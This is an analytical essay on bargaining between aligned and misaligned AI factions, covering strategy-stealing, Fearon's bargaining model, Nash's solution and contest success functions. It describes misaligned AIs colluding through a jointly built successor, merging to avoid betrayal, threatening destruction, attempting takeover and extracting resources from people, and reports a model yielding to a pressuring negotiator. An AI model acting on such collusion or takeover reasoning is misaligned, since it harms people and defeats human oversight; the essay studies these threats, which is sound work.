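*A Common Sense Case for Mutually Misaligned AGIs Allying* gives two reasons why the offer might fail, although it is about humans bargaining with misaligned AIs, not an aligned AI doing so. First, the AIs might make their alliance binding by jointly building a successor whose goals are a weighted mixture of their own, then handing it all their resources. Anyone who joins has to be able to check that the successor has the promised goals. Humans who haven't solved alignment can't do this, and the AIs have no reason to teach them, since another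 member would mean smaller shares for the rest.

The essay illustrates the second reason with a member of a pre-industrial tribe whose land two rival industrial nations want to colonise. The nations hate each other far more than they hate the tribe, so the tribesman offers to help one of them against the other. But the two nations' representatives meet each other much more often than they meet him. The nation he approached hints at his offer while seeking an edge in some other negotiation, its rival grows suspicious, and the trap he proposed loses its value. Eventually the rival makes a better offer than he could. The nations have no loyalty to each other, but they divide the land between them because they can bargain faster and understand each other better.

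Both reasons apply much less to an aligned AI that is as capable as the others, because it could inspect the successor and keep up with the talks. They apply again if it has to stop and consult people before agreeing to anything, or if the people it serves won't accept a deal they can't check themselves. The essay's case also rests on a story and some historical comparisons, which make such an alliance plausible but don't show how often one would form.

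*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a scenario from AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. It describes an alliance of this kind, but the aligned AI gets to negotiate with it. Two misaligned AIs with different goals, one American and one Chinese, merge into a single system made of hundreds of thousands of copies of both, so that neither can betray the other. They later bargain with Elara-3, an aligned AI working with the US government. One of the three AIs gets half of space, and the other two get a quarter each.

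The misaligned pair would probably have lost an all-out war, but Elara-3 still gets much less than its power would suggest because it fears the destruction the pair threatens to cause. Although a scenario can't show that such a split is likely, this one illustrates that taking part in the bargaining doesn't ensure a proportional share when the other parties have already joined forces.

### Where the proof and the world differ

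The proof assumes that a unit of resources is equally useful to whoever holds it. Suppose instead that safety precautions make aligned AIs a fifth less effective. A majority with 90 percent of the resources would then count for 72 against its rival's 10. It could form seven rival-sized teams, and the share it can secure would fall only slightly, from 90 to 87.5 percent. But an aligned majority with 55 percent would count for 44 against 45, so it would effectively be the minority and would lose its guarantee.

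In the extreme case, which Christiano considers the most important failure, nobody can align smart AIs at all. If every smart AI inevitably wanted to fill the universe with paperclips, building one would be a good strategy for someone who wanted paperclips, and nobody who wanted anything else could copy it.

The argument also assumes that the majority knows its rival's policy. It doesn't need to know the rival's actual moves, because each team randomizes independently. If the majority knows all the relevant facts about the world, it doesn't need to know the policy either. The contest is then a two-sided game over a fixed total, and von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that if a side can secure 90 percent against any policy it knows, it also has a single policy that secures 90 percent against all of them.

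Not knowing the rival's policy does matter when the world is uncertain too. Suppose that in the solar panel example, a majority with 90 percent of the money knows neither what colour the sun will turn nor which panels its rival is buying. It can guarantee itself the largest share by buying equal amounts of each. If the rival spends everything on green panels and the sun turns green, the majority has 45 useful panels for every 10 of its rival's, or 82 percent of the total. A rival that bets secretly, or knows something the majority doesn't, can therefore get more than its proportional share.

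A rival could also take advantage of being copied. Wei Dai described one that adopts a strange belief that implies it would win a future war. An AI that copied the belief would expect to lose the war, and would accept a very bad deal to avoid it. Christiano replied to this and similar worries that he was imagining an aligned AI that uses whatever procedure the rival used to find its strategy, not one that literally watches the rival and imitates it.

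That reply also helps with a difficulty that Taylor raised. In the simple games, any player can take any action, but in reality the best way to gain resources depends on where a faction is and what it already has. A faction in a desert can't copy a rival's fishing fleet, so it would have to copy the rival's general method for turning circumstances into a plan. Taylor didn't think it was obvious how to extract that method from the rival's policy, but a faction that can already plan as well as its rival doesn't need to.

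Even then, each of Christiano's 99 groups would have to be as well coordinated as the misaligned AI. He thought this might be difficult, because AIs with goals that are easy to write down could agree on an explicit compromise and work together very efficiently, while people who want to keep their options open have less to write down. He suggested a lottery in which many people pool their influence and one wins control of it, perhaps after they all agree on limits to what the winner may do. He also suggested dividing the proceeds fairly and deciding later how to use them. He expected such methods to work well enough to keep the problem small.

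The proof also requires the total to stay fixed. In the fishery experiments, an uncooperative agent could take a large part of a much smaller catch, and wars also shrink the total, on a larger scale. Wei Dai returned to this point in April 2026 with a game in which one side would rather see its rival win than see both lose, and so does best by surrendering at the start. A faction that would rather see both lose can't be pressured into surrendering this way, and the more careful faction can't copy it without giving up its caution.

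Christiano lists eleven ways the argument could fail: misaligned AI, values that drift over generations, institutions with their own agendas, humans' physical fragility, their vulnerability to manipulation, some values being easier to argue for than others, threats in bargaining, recklessness, agents with simple goals coordinating more easily, strange effects of simulated civilisations, and people spending on things other than long-run influence.

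### Can an AI that defers to people copy a subtle strategy?

Christiano hopes to build AI that serves its user's short-term preferences, including the preference to stay in control, instead of working directly towards some long-term goal. Wei Dai's main objection under Christiano's post was that such an AI would respect its user's mistakes, while a misaligned rival would plan far ahead and take advantage of them. If the user failed to understand a complex or subtle strategy, for example, the AI would be unable to copy it, even if it was clever enough to carry it out.

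Christiano answered that he had broader preferences in mind. The user would tell the AI something like "make money and ensure that I stay in control of it", or simply "acquire influence that I can apply to anything", rather than "start a car company, because those are supposed to be profitable". The AI could work out which resources were worth having, using everything that a misaligned AI would know about them.

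Wei Dai pointed out that this was broader than what Christiano had described elsewhere, such as an AI that learns that its user wants an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. He suspected that Christiano used "short-term preferences" to mean narrow wishes when arguing that the AI would be safe, and much broader ones when arguing that it could compete. Christiano explained that the narrow versions were steps in a training process, and that the finished AI would act on what its user would want after ideal reflection. He accepted that his terms had been confusing.

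Christiano argued that if users expect their rivals' resources to turn out more useful than their own, an AI that serves them well would go after the same resources. The disagreement is clearest in Wei Dai's reply, which imagines a person playing chess against a superhuman AI. The person may know that the AI is getting better positions, but can only fix this by letting another AI choose every move with the sole aim of winning, which means giving up any preferences about how to win. Christiano had written that he would not have much time to continue, and he did not answer the chess example.

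Letting an AI choose the moves is fairly safe in chess, because anyone can see who has won. It's riskier with a company or an army, because the owner has to judge whether they still control something run on plans they can't follow. So Wei Dai's objection is very strong against an AI that acts only on plans its user understands. An AI that does what its user would approve of after a full explanation could match a rival's subtlest strategies, but the user has to trust its judgement about what they would approve of. Christiano agreed that such an AI must already be trying to do the right thing, and he thought the approach would fail mainly in cases where the AI wasn't.

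## How the odds of winning a fight set a peaceful division

An aligned faction that can match its rivals' strategies could still do badly by fighting them, since war damages both sides. That damage, together with each side's chance of winning, determines which peaceful divisions both would accept.

### The bargaining range

The standard model comes from *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995), a political science paper on why countries fight when war is so destructive. Two countries, A and B, want to divide something worth 1 in total, such as territory, and x is A's share. If they fight, A wins with probability p, and the winner takes everything. Whoever wins, A loses c_A and B loses c_B from the fighting itself.

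Suppose that A and B both value territory linearly. If A fights, it gets everything with probability p and loses c_A either way, so a war is worth p − c_A to A, and A should accept any larger share. B wins with probability 1 − p, so a war is worth 1 − p − c_B to B. If a deal gives A a share x, B gets 1 − x, which is better for B than fighting as long as x is below p + c_B. Both sides therefore prefer a deal to a war whenever A's share is between p − c_A and p + c_B. The width of this bargaining range is c_A + c_B, the total that the two sides would lose by fighting.

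In Fearon's example, two players bargain over $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each player on average, so both prefer any split that gives each of them between $31 and $69 to fighting.

Now let A be an aligned faction with a one-in-ten chance of beating a misaligned rival, B (p = 0.10). Suppose a war would inflict losses equal to 2 percent of the value of total victory on A (c_A = 0.02) and 5 percent on B (c_B = 0.05). The range then runs from 0.08 to 0.15. A peaceful deal saves 7 percentage points. If the two sides divide this surplus equally, each gets 3.5 points more than its minimum, so the aligned faction gets 11.5 percent and its rival gets 88.5 percent.

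The aligned faction gets a share above its 10 percent odds of winning because a war would hurt its rival more. If the harms were swapped, the range would be 5 to 12 percent, and an equal division of the surplus would give the aligned faction 8.5 percent. This second case may be more realistic, because an aligned faction cares about the people who would die in a war between AIs and a misaligned faction may not.

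The losses from fighting are measured relative to what the winner gains. As Fearon points out, two countries with little to win from each other have large losses in this sense, even if neither expects much damage. For AI factions, the losses could be relatively small. If the prize is mostly distant stars, as Christiano assumes, a war on Earth would do very little damage compared with the prize's value. If each side lost the equivalent of a thousandth of the total, the range would be 9.9 to 10.1 percent. The division would then follow the odds almost exactly, but neither side would gain much from keeping the peace.

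Fearon's result requires three assumptions. A must have some true probability p of winning, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Neither side can prefer a gamble to a guaranteed share equal to the gamble's average outcome. And whatever they are bargaining over must be divisible. If all three hold, giving A a share p and B the rest is better for both sides than fighting, because each gets for certain what a war would give it on average and avoids the losses of war.

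The last assumption is less restrictive than it looks, because people can raffle things they can't divide. Fearon mentions that Mafia dons apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families. Even if a good deal exists, though, the two sides may not find it or trust each other to keep it.

### Nash's solution

The bargaining range does not determine which division the two sides will choose. In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. Each side's gain is how much better it does than at the disagreement point, which is the outcome if bargaining fails.

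Nash showed that his bargaining rule is the only one that meets four conditions. It must leave no way to make one side better off without making the other worse off, and it must treat two sides in identical positions identically. The outcome must also stay the same if either side's utility is measured in different units, or if options the two sides wouldn't have chosen are removed.

In the example above, the aligned faction gains x − 0.08 from a deal and its rival gains 0.15 − x. The product of these gains is largest when x is halfway between 0.08 and 0.15, so Nash's solution is again 11.5 percent. When both sides have linear returns, Nash's solution divides the surplus equally.

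The result is quite different if the aligned faction has diminishing returns. Suppose that fighting is free, that the aligned faction's utility is the square root of its share, and that its rival's utility is linear. If the aligned faction has a one-in-ten chance of winning everything, fighting gives it an expected utility of 0.10, the same as a certain 1 percent. The rival expects 90 percent from a war, so it won't give up more than 10 percent. Both sides therefore prefer peace to war if the aligned faction gets between 1 and 10 percent.

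| Aligned faction's share | Its gain over fighting | Rival's gain over fighting | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.090 | 0 |
| 3% | 0.073 | 0.070 | 0.0051 |
| 4.8% | 0.119 | 0.052 | 0.0062 |
| 7% | 0.165 | 0.030 | 0.0049 |
| 10% | 0.216 | 0 | 0 |

To find the exact maximum, let s be the square root of the aligned faction's share. The product is (s − 0.1)(0.1 − s²), which is largest when 3s² − 0.2s − 0.1 = 0. This gives s ≈ 0.219 and a share of about 4.8 percent.

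The aligned faction gets less than half of the share its odds would suggest, because it badly wants to avoid the nine-in-ten chance of ending up with nothing. It still prefers this deal to fighting, since its utility is 0.219 under the deal and 0.10 if it fights. If its utility curve is also the right measure of human values, then with a tenth of the power it gets about a twentieth of the resources and more than a fifth of the value.

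The rival's curve matters as well. The next table keeps the one-in-ten odds and free fighting but varies both curves.

| Aligned faction's returns | Rival's returns | Aligned faction's share |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear | 10% |
| Square root | Linear | 4.8% |
| Linear | Square root | 14.5% |
| Square root | Square root | 8.4% |

These shares don't depend much on using Nash's rule. A well-known alternative, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could have gotten. When only the aligned faction has square-root returns, this solution gives that faction 4.9 percent instead of 4.8.

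A rival whose returns diminish steeply enough will settle for almost nothing. Forethought imagines an AI that gets nearly all the satisfaction it can from a few hundred dollars. The AI thinks it has a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe and a 51 percent chance of receiving any payment that people promise it. It would cooperate for about $394. But no sum would be enough if it thought it was more likely to win than to be paid.

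### When caution helps

A cautious bargainer usually gets less, but *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982) describes an exception for deals that are themselves gambles. If such a deal might leave a player worse off than having no deal, a more cautious player needs better terms to accept it.

This could apply to AI factions if the alternative to a deal is a standoff instead of a war. Suppose the aligned faction securely holds 10 percent of the resources. Its rival proposes that they pool everything in a joint project, with a one-in-five chance of leaving the aligned faction with nothing. With linear returns, the aligned faction should ask for at least 12.5 percent if the project succeeds. With square-root returns, which make it more cautious, it should ask for at least 15.6 percent. Caution raises the share it should demand here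 because its alternative is safe, but would lower that share if the alternative were a war it would probably lose.

Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, argue that the link between caution and weak bargaining is "highly fragile" even in Nash's framework. The standard result assumes that one bargainer is more risk-averse across all outcomes, and it is much less reliable if that holds for only almost all of them. Real AIs are unlikely to have utility curves as simple as a square root, so the 4.8 percent illustrates how far the share could fall and is not a forecast.

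### How current models bargain

Nash's solution also assumes that both sides are equally good at bargaining, which isn't true of today's AIs when the other side gets aggressive. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tested models on tasks where they had to split resources with a teammate, and the best split was the one with the highest combined value to both.

In one task, two groups were dividing food, water and firewood for a camping trip. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 asked what each side needed and proposed a split worth 39 points in total, the maximum possible. The other group's leader wanted the water and firewood for a sick grandfather and threatened to walk away. Opus then accepted the leader's proposal, worth 37 points.

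Leading models found the best split every time when they worked alone and could see both sides' needs. With an ordinary teammate, they found it in 84 percent of runs. When the teammate pushed, used guilt and threatened to leave, they met all of the task's success criteria in only 14 percent. The models clearly handled pressure badly, but the 84 and 14 percent figures aren't directly comparable, because meeting all the criteria may be harder than finding the best split.

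An aligned AI that bargained like this could get less than its odds of winning a fight justify. It may be accommodating because it was trained to please users, and a misaligned AI might not behave the same way. But the tasks were friendly and low-stakes, and developers could train an AI to negotiate much harder on people's behalf.

### Factions with other goals

*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) applies Fearon's reasoning to factions competing to control the first AGI. In one example, some competitors want to fill the future with flourishing minds and have a chance p of winning, while the others want to fill it with paperclips. If both sides are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about the average outcome, each can treat its chance of winning everything as if it already owned that fraction of the universe.

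They can then trade planets for stars. The paperclip makers want planets with plenty of iron and carbon, and the other side wants stars to power its simulations, so each can get more of what it wants than it would from a division based on the odds alone.

Tomasik considers a dispute between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists, who want to prevent the suffering in them. Each side assigns 100 to total victory and 0 to defeat, so with even odds, fighting has an expected value of 50 for each. But the welfarists could remove the animals that the ecologists care about least, such as insects that the larger animals don't depend on. Both sides might value that compromise at 60.

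If the ecologists have an 80 percent chance of winning a fight, Nash's solution gives them about 88 percent of what they want and gives the welfarists, who have a 20 percent chance, about 34 percent. Both sides do better than their odds. The two figures add up to more than 100 percent because the sides want partly different things.

If two risk-neutral factions want exactly the same resources for incompatible purposes, and fighting wastes nothing, these gains disappear. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* similarly argues that if a single human bloc and a single AI bloc both value resources linearly, they are in a zero-sum game and have nothing to trade.

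The notes also illustrate how distrust can greatly increase the share people must offer. Suppose people sincerely offer an AI half of all future resources, but there is only a 50 percent chance that they will follow through, and the AI discounts the offer by another half because it can't fully trust the evidence. The offer is then worth only an eighth of the resources to the AI. That might be enough to prevent a takeover attempt with a 10 percent chance of success, but people would have promised half of all future resources to prevent it.

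Some factions would rather gamble on winning everything than accept a share. Tomasik imagines an agent that thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size, so the agent would prefer a 50 percent chance of getting all the matter in the universe to a guarantee of half. He thinks such agents are rare.

As noted earlier, an aligned faction with squared returns won't give up a one-in-ten chance of everything for less than about a 32 percent share. If fighting causes no losses, a rival with linear returns would offer at most 10 percent. If war means a loss of 2 percent for the aligned faction and 5 percent for its rival, as before, the aligned faction would accept 28 percent, but its rival would still offer no more than 15 percent.

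The two sides could still avoid a war by holding a lottery for the whole prize. The aligned faction should accept any lottery that gives it more than an 8 percent chance of winning, and its rival should accept any that gives the aligned faction less than a 15 percent chance. These limits are the same as in the original bargaining range, but they apply to chances of winning instead of shares. If the loser honoured the result, the outcome would be roughly proportional in expectation, even though one side would get everything.

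Tomasik suggests that each side's odds of winning may be roughly proportional to its resources, including political and cultural ones, and adds that its potential for growth matters too. He compares a small, growing movement to a startup deciding whether to sell. Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010, and by 2012 its market value was lower than that. A faction that expects to grow should hold out for a larger share than its present odds would give it, but waiting may leave it worse off.

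### A deal that leaves people worse off than before AI

Both sides prefer any deal in the bargaining range to a war, but a deal can be better than war and still be bad for one side. A shopkeeper who pays a gangster for protection avoids having the shop burned down, but is worse off than if the gangster had never come to town. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, argues that people could end up in a similar position with AI.

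The argument depends on the difference between people's position before AI and their disagreement point, which is what they would have if bargaining broke down. In that case, an AI might outbid people for land, energy and materials instead of going to war. Bargaining guarantees people only their disagreement point, which can be well below what they had before AI.

In Mohseni's model, people and an AI divide one unit of resources. The AI makes the resources people hold more productive, so people need only part of the unit to be as well off as when they had all of it. If resources become three times as productive, for example, people need a third of the unit.

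An AI that doesn't care about people gives up resources only if people have some leverage over it. It may depend on labour, chips or other things they supply, and they may be able to make it worse off if bargaining fails. Mohseni measures this dependence and this loss as fractions of what the AI could produce with all the resources and full human cooperation. People can be as well off as before only if the two fractions add up to more than the share they need.

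Suppose the AI would lose 20 percent of its productivity without human help, and people can't hurt it in any other way. Then it won't give them more than 20 percent of the resources. If people need a third of the resources, they can be at most about 71 percent as well off as they were before AI, by the model's measure of human welfare. They should still take the deal if they would lose half of what they originally had when bargaining broke down.

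People may do worse than their leverage would allow, because the AI may also be the stronger bargainer, for example by being more patient or faster to act. As its bargaining power approaches the maximum, what people get falls toward their disagreement point or the minimum that keeps their work going, whichever is larger. In Mohseni's main illustration, people fall below their pre-AI position while the AI could still reach only about a third of its full productivity without them.

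Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of assumptions. A deal that benefited both sides was possible in 62 percent of them, but when the AI didn't care about people, the two sides reached such a deal in only 37 percent. The difference came from the AI's bargaining power. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose for the assumptions, so they aren't estimates of how likely each outcome is.

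An AI that cares about people could give them a good deal even if they had no leverage. How much it needs to care depends on its other goals. If it can always use more resources, then the more capable it becomes, the more it gives up by leaving some to people, so the alignment required approaches perfection. If it can use only a limited amount, partial alignment can be enough.

One objection is that an AI that doesn't need people has no reason to bother them. Mohseni accepts that people keep what they had if the AI can get what it wants without taking any of it. But an AI with insatiable goals would want their resources too. Another objection is that economic growth will make people very cheap to support. That would lower the share they need, but it wouldn't give an indifferent AI any reason to provide it.

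Mohseni treats all the AIs as a single party for most of these results. In a mixed population, aligned AIs could fight on the human side, which would give people leverage even over a rival that needed nothing from them. In Fearon's terms, a misaligned faction would offer at most p + c_B of the total to avoid a fight, because that is the share it expects to lose by fighting. In the example with one-in-ten odds, this share is 15 percent.

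With 15 percent of resources, people would therefore need those resources to become at least 6.7 times as productive to be as well off as before AI. With 11.5 percent, they would need them to become about 8.7 times as productive. Advanced AI could plausibly produce that much growth, so a small share might still leave people richer than today. But their leverage depends on what they can do to the rival relative to its own capability, so the aligned AIs would have to keep up as the rival became more capable.

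### Rivals that limit each other's greed

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, is more optimistic about people who can't win a fight. Thompson considers a misaligned superintelligence that makes paperclips and wants the zinc that people produce. It gives no weight to their welfare and is too powerful for any government to punish, but it has equally powerful rivals, and people can move to a rival's territory.

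In each period, the AI can trade for zinc, steal all of it, or "skim", which means taking little enough that people stay. Stealing yields the most at first, but people then leave and take much of their production with them. Suppose stealing gets the AI 10 units in the first period and 2 in each later period, while skimming gets it 6 in every period. Skimming is at least as good if the AI values a unit next period at least half as much as a unit today. At 90 percent, skimming is worth 60 units in total and stealing 28.

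In general, let S be what the AI gets by stealing, T what it gets by skimming, and s what it gets in each period after people leave. If it values next period's income at a fraction d of today's, it skims whenever d(S − s) is at least S − T. In the example, if people could take less with them, leaving the AI 5 units per period instead of 2, it would skim only if d were at least 0.8. When people can take more with them, a less patient AI will still skim rather than steal.

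Thompson finds that even a superintelligence without competitors would take less than everything if it was patient, because people who lose all they make have little reason to make more. If an AI had only one chance to steal, people could produce just enough to live on, and a sufficiently patient AI would then pay them in advance for anything extra. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if the AI is impatient and people can neither punish it nor leave.

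The future income the AI would lose by taking everything from people works much like a cost of war in Fearon's model. Even if people have no chance of winning a fight, the AI should leave them something as long as that loss exceeds what it would gain. This can keep people alive and productive, but their share has little to do with proportionality, because it depends on how useful and mobile they are. They also do worse than if the AI traded with them honestly.

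Thompson and Mohseni disagree mainly about whether AI will keep needing people, and less about bargaining. Thompson expects human work to stay valuable because even if a superintelligence could do every job better, it would have better uses for its time. Mohseni replies that this work must be worth more to AI than the share people need, which gets harder as AI becomes able to do without them. Competition between AIs can raise the price of human help to its full value to them, but the price will fall to zero if that value does.

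In a mixed population, an aligned rival could offer people a refuge where nobody took a share of what they produced. Misaligned AIs that still needed human work would then have to demand less to keep people from leaving. This protection would fail if the misaligned AIs colluded to close their borders, or if the aligned AI's territory was too small to take in many people.

### When odds and resources diverge

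Fearon's bargaining range has no term for resources. Resources affect a peaceful division only by changing the odds of winning or the costs of fighting. The table shows outcomes for an aligned faction as its chance of winning varies and its share of resources stays at a tenth. Both sides have linear returns, and a war costs them 2 and 5 percent, as before.

| Aligned faction's chance of winning | Range of acceptable shares | Share if they divide the surplus equally |
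|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% to 6% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 8% to 15% | 11.5% |
| 30% | 28% to 35% | 31.5% |

In the first row, the aligned faction would rather surrender than fight, because it would lose more in a war than its slim chance of victory could justify. It still gets 2.5 percent because its rival also wants to avoid the losses of a war. In the last row, a faction that is small but hard to defeat gets about three times its starting share of the resources. A faction that starts with a tenth of the resources gets a tenth in a peaceful settlement only if that share gives it about a one-in-ten chance of winning a war and both sides would lose about the same amount by fighting.

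## How resources turn into odds of winning

A faction with a tenth of the resources has a one-in-ten chance of winning only if fighting works in a particular way. Economists model fighting with a contest success function, a formula that turns the resources each side commits to a fight into its chance of winning. *Economics of Conflict* likens these formulas to production functions, which relate a factory's inputs to its output. But the two sides' inputs in a conflict combine against each other, as Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025) put it in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, rather than working together as a factory's do.

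### Decisiveness

The most common version of the formula is

p = s^m / (s^m + (1 − s)^m)

where s is one side's share of the resources that both sides commit, p is its chance of winning, and m is the decisiveness of the contest. A side with a tenth of the resources faces a rival with nine times as much. If m is 1, the odds against it are nine to one. If m is 2, they are nine squared, or 81 to one, and if m is 0.5 they are only three to one. The table shows the chance of winning for three shares of the resources.

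| Decisiveness (m) | With 10% of the resources | With 30% | With 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.0014 | 0.073 | 0.35 |

Odds are therefore proportional to resources only when m = 1. A small faction's odds depend heavily on the exponent, while a faction with 45 percent of the resources has a decent chance in every row.

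Skaperdas and Vaidya set the exponent m to 1 for most of their analysis, for simplicity. They note that economists typically assume m is at most 1 because this ensures an equilibrium in which neither side has to randomise its effort. That is a good reason to make the assumption in a textbook, but it isn't evidence about the value of m in real wars.

The limited evidence points to higher values of m, at least for battles. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, argues that an army gains most from reinforcements when they turn a slightly smaller force into a slightly larger one. A study of combat between Allied and German forces in the Second World War found roughly this pattern. The formula can't produce this pattern when m is 1 or less, because each extra unit then adds less than the one before, starting from the first. In the classic Lanchester equations of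 combat, the larger force (adjusted for quality) always wins, which corresponds to an infinite m.

Hirshleifer also points out that p can stand for either a chance of winning everything or a share of the prize. With m = 1, the same formula describes both a proportional split and a lottery that is proportional in expectation. Which one happens depends on how the fighting is organised. Suppose a faction has a 10 percent chance of winning each battle, and each battle decides who gets one of a thousand territories. If the battles are independent, the faction will end up with about a hundred territories. But if a war over a single prize goes to whoever wins three battles out of five, the same faction has less than a 1 percent chance of winning the war. The war then has a decisiveness slightly above 2, even though each battle has a decisiveness of 1.

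A unit of resources may also be worth more to one side than to the other. Skaperdas and Vaidya add a weight for built-in advantages such as better military technology or favourable geography. If m is 1, a faction with a tenth of the resources has a 10 percent chance of winning without this weight. A weight that triples the faction's odds raises its chance to 25 percent, while one that favours its rival by the same factor lowers it to 3.6 percent. An alignment tax would act as a weight against the aligned faction.

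### When the size of the gap matters

In the formula above, only the ratio of the two sides' resources matters. Hirshleifer proposed an alternative that depends on the difference between them:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(C₂ − C₁)))

Here C₁ and C₂ are the amounts that the two sides commit, and k sets how much each unit of difference between them matters. With k at 0.04, the value in Hirshleifer's examples, a side that commits a tenth of the total has a 42 percent chance of winning when the amounts are 1 and 9, a 4 percent chance when they are 10 and 90, and about a 0.2 percent chance when they are 20 and 180. If this formula is right and k stays fixed, an arms build-up that leaves each side's share unchanged still moves the contest toward winner-take-all.

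Under the difference formula, a side that doesn't fight can keep something, because the victor has to find and extract the spoils. Under the ratio formula, that side loses everything to a rival that commits anything at all, so disarming is never safe. In one of Hirshleifer's examples of the difference formula, the prize is worth four times as much to one side as to the other. The side that values it more commits about 66 units, while the other commits none and still keeps 6.7 percent.

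Hirshleifer expected the ratio formula to suit open battlefields with good information, and the difference formula to suit conflicts with refuges, poor information and a winning side that tires. A war between AIs could be of either type, since computer networks offer few natural refuges but hidden data centres or remote colonies might offer many.

### When rivals can coexist

Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, asked when rivals can coexist with no authority above them. In his model, each side divides its effort between using the resources it holds and fighting to take or defend resources. He found that coexistence lasts only if decisiveness is low enough for extra fighting effort to have strongly diminishing returns and each side's income stays above the minimum it needs to survive. Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, describes the breakdown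 in Hirshleifer's model as abrupt and says it occurs at a decisiveness above one.

A simplified version shows why 1 is the critical value. Suppose both sides always commit the same fraction of their resources to fighting, and each round of fighting sets their shares for the next. One faction starts with 10 percent. If m is 0.5, it has 25 percent after one round, 37 percent after two and 43 percent after three, and it approaches half. If m is 2, it has 1.2 percent after one round and 0.015 percent after two. It keeps its 10 percent only if m is exactly 1.

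In this simplified version, a proportional split doesn't last through repeated fighting unless the decisiveness m is exactly 1. Even with m at 1.1, ten rounds would reduce the faction from 10 percent to about 0.3 percent. When m is below 1, the starting shares eventually stop mattering, and the split depends on how hard each side fights. If m is 0.5 and one side commits twice as large a fraction of its resources as the other, that side ends up with two-thirds of the total, whatever it started with.

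Hausken reached the opposite conclusion about high decisiveness by modelling each side as a group of individuals who would each like the others to do the fighting. In this model, rivals can coexist even when m is above one, and the balance becomes gradually easier to upset as m rises, with no sudden collapse. This is reassuring about human groups, but it may not carry over to a faction made of copies of one AI, since copies working towards the same outcome would have little reason to leave the fighting to each other.

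### The paradox of power

The odds depend on what each side commits to the fight, which can be very different from what it owns. Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, argues that poorer contenders often gain ground on richer ones because they have reason to put a larger share of their resources into fighting. The richer side gains only when decisiveness is high enough. Hirshleifer uses this to explain why politics sometimes redistributes income from the rich to the poor.

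*The Paradox of Power* (Heley 2022) restates the model's equations, in which each side splits its resources between production and fighting. Everything they produce goes into a common pool, and the fighting determines how they divide it. A poor side gives up little by producing less, because its output is a small part of the pool, while a rich side that neglects production substantially shrinks the pool it depends on.

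In this example, one faction has 10 units of resources, its rival has 90, and each unit of productive effort yields one unit of output. When m is 1, the poorer faction does best by committing all 10 units to fighting. If the rival commits F units to fighting, it produces 90 − F and keeps a fraction F/(F + 10) of that output. The rival keeps the most when F is about 21.6, which leaves the poorer faction with 10/31.6, or 32 percent, of a pool of about 68 units. The table gives the results for other values of m, and the poorer faction commits everything to fighting in those cases too.

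| Decisiveness (m) | Rival's fighting effort, out of 90 | Total output | Poorer faction's share | Poorer faction's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 74 | 44% | 32 |
| 1 | 22 | 68 | 32% | 22 |
| 2 | 22 | 68 | 17% | 11 |
| 3 | 21 | 69 | 10% | 7 |
| 4 | 19 | 71 | 7% | 5 |

If neither side fought and each kept its own output, the poorer faction would have an income of 10. Its income is higher than that when m is 2 or less, and its share of the output stays above 10 percent until m is about 3. Even m = 1 doesn't give a proportional result here, because the two sides commit such different fractions of what they have.

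An aligned faction might not be able to use this strategy fully, since it has people to look after. If it had to keep half its resources in production, its share would be 22 percent when m is 1 and just under 10 percent when m is 2. A misaligned minority with no people to support could commit all its resources to fighting. The results also depend heavily on the common pool. A faction that can hide or protect its own output has less to gain from fighting, and a poor rival can't live off that output.

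### Attack and defence at different scales

Unlike these formulas, the offence-defence balance distinguishes between attacking and defending. It compares the cost of a successful attack with the cost of preventing it. If an attacker needs $3 million of forces to defeat $1 million of defences, the balance is 3 to 1 under a common definition. That definition implies that $6 million would defeat $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that it might not, because the balance can change as both sides invest more.

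Their model of software flaws illustrates this. A defender's systems contain a fixed number of flaws, and the attacker and the defender each search for them at random. The defender patches whatever it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws it has found and the defender hasn't. If there are 100 flaws, and the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, the attacker can expect to have A × (1 − D/100) usable ones. The table compares an attacker that makes the same effort as the defender with one that makes nine times the effort until it has found all 100.

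| Flaws the defender finds | Usable flaws for an equal attacker | Usable flaws for an attacker with nine times the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 10 | 9 | 81 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

When both sides search little, they rarely find the same flaws, so more searching by both helps the attacker. Once the defender starts to run out of flaws to find, more searching by both helps the defender. By the fourth row, the attacker's ninefold advantage in resources makes almost no difference. A defender with a tenth of the total effort can therefore be nearly helpless or completely safe, depending on how much both sides search.

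Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions. In one version of their model, a front has ten points, an attacker needs twice the defender's strength to break through at a point, and only one unit of force fits at each point. If each side has two units, the attacker concentrates on two points and gets more than half of its force through. If each side has five, the defender can station half a unit at every point, and nobody gets through. Against those five units, an attacker with 45 would also fail, because it could still fit only one at each point. Their example is the Maginot Line, which France didn't extend along the Belgian border, apparently in part because of the cost. Germany invaded through the gap. They suggest the invasion might have been much harder if both sides had had twice the resources.

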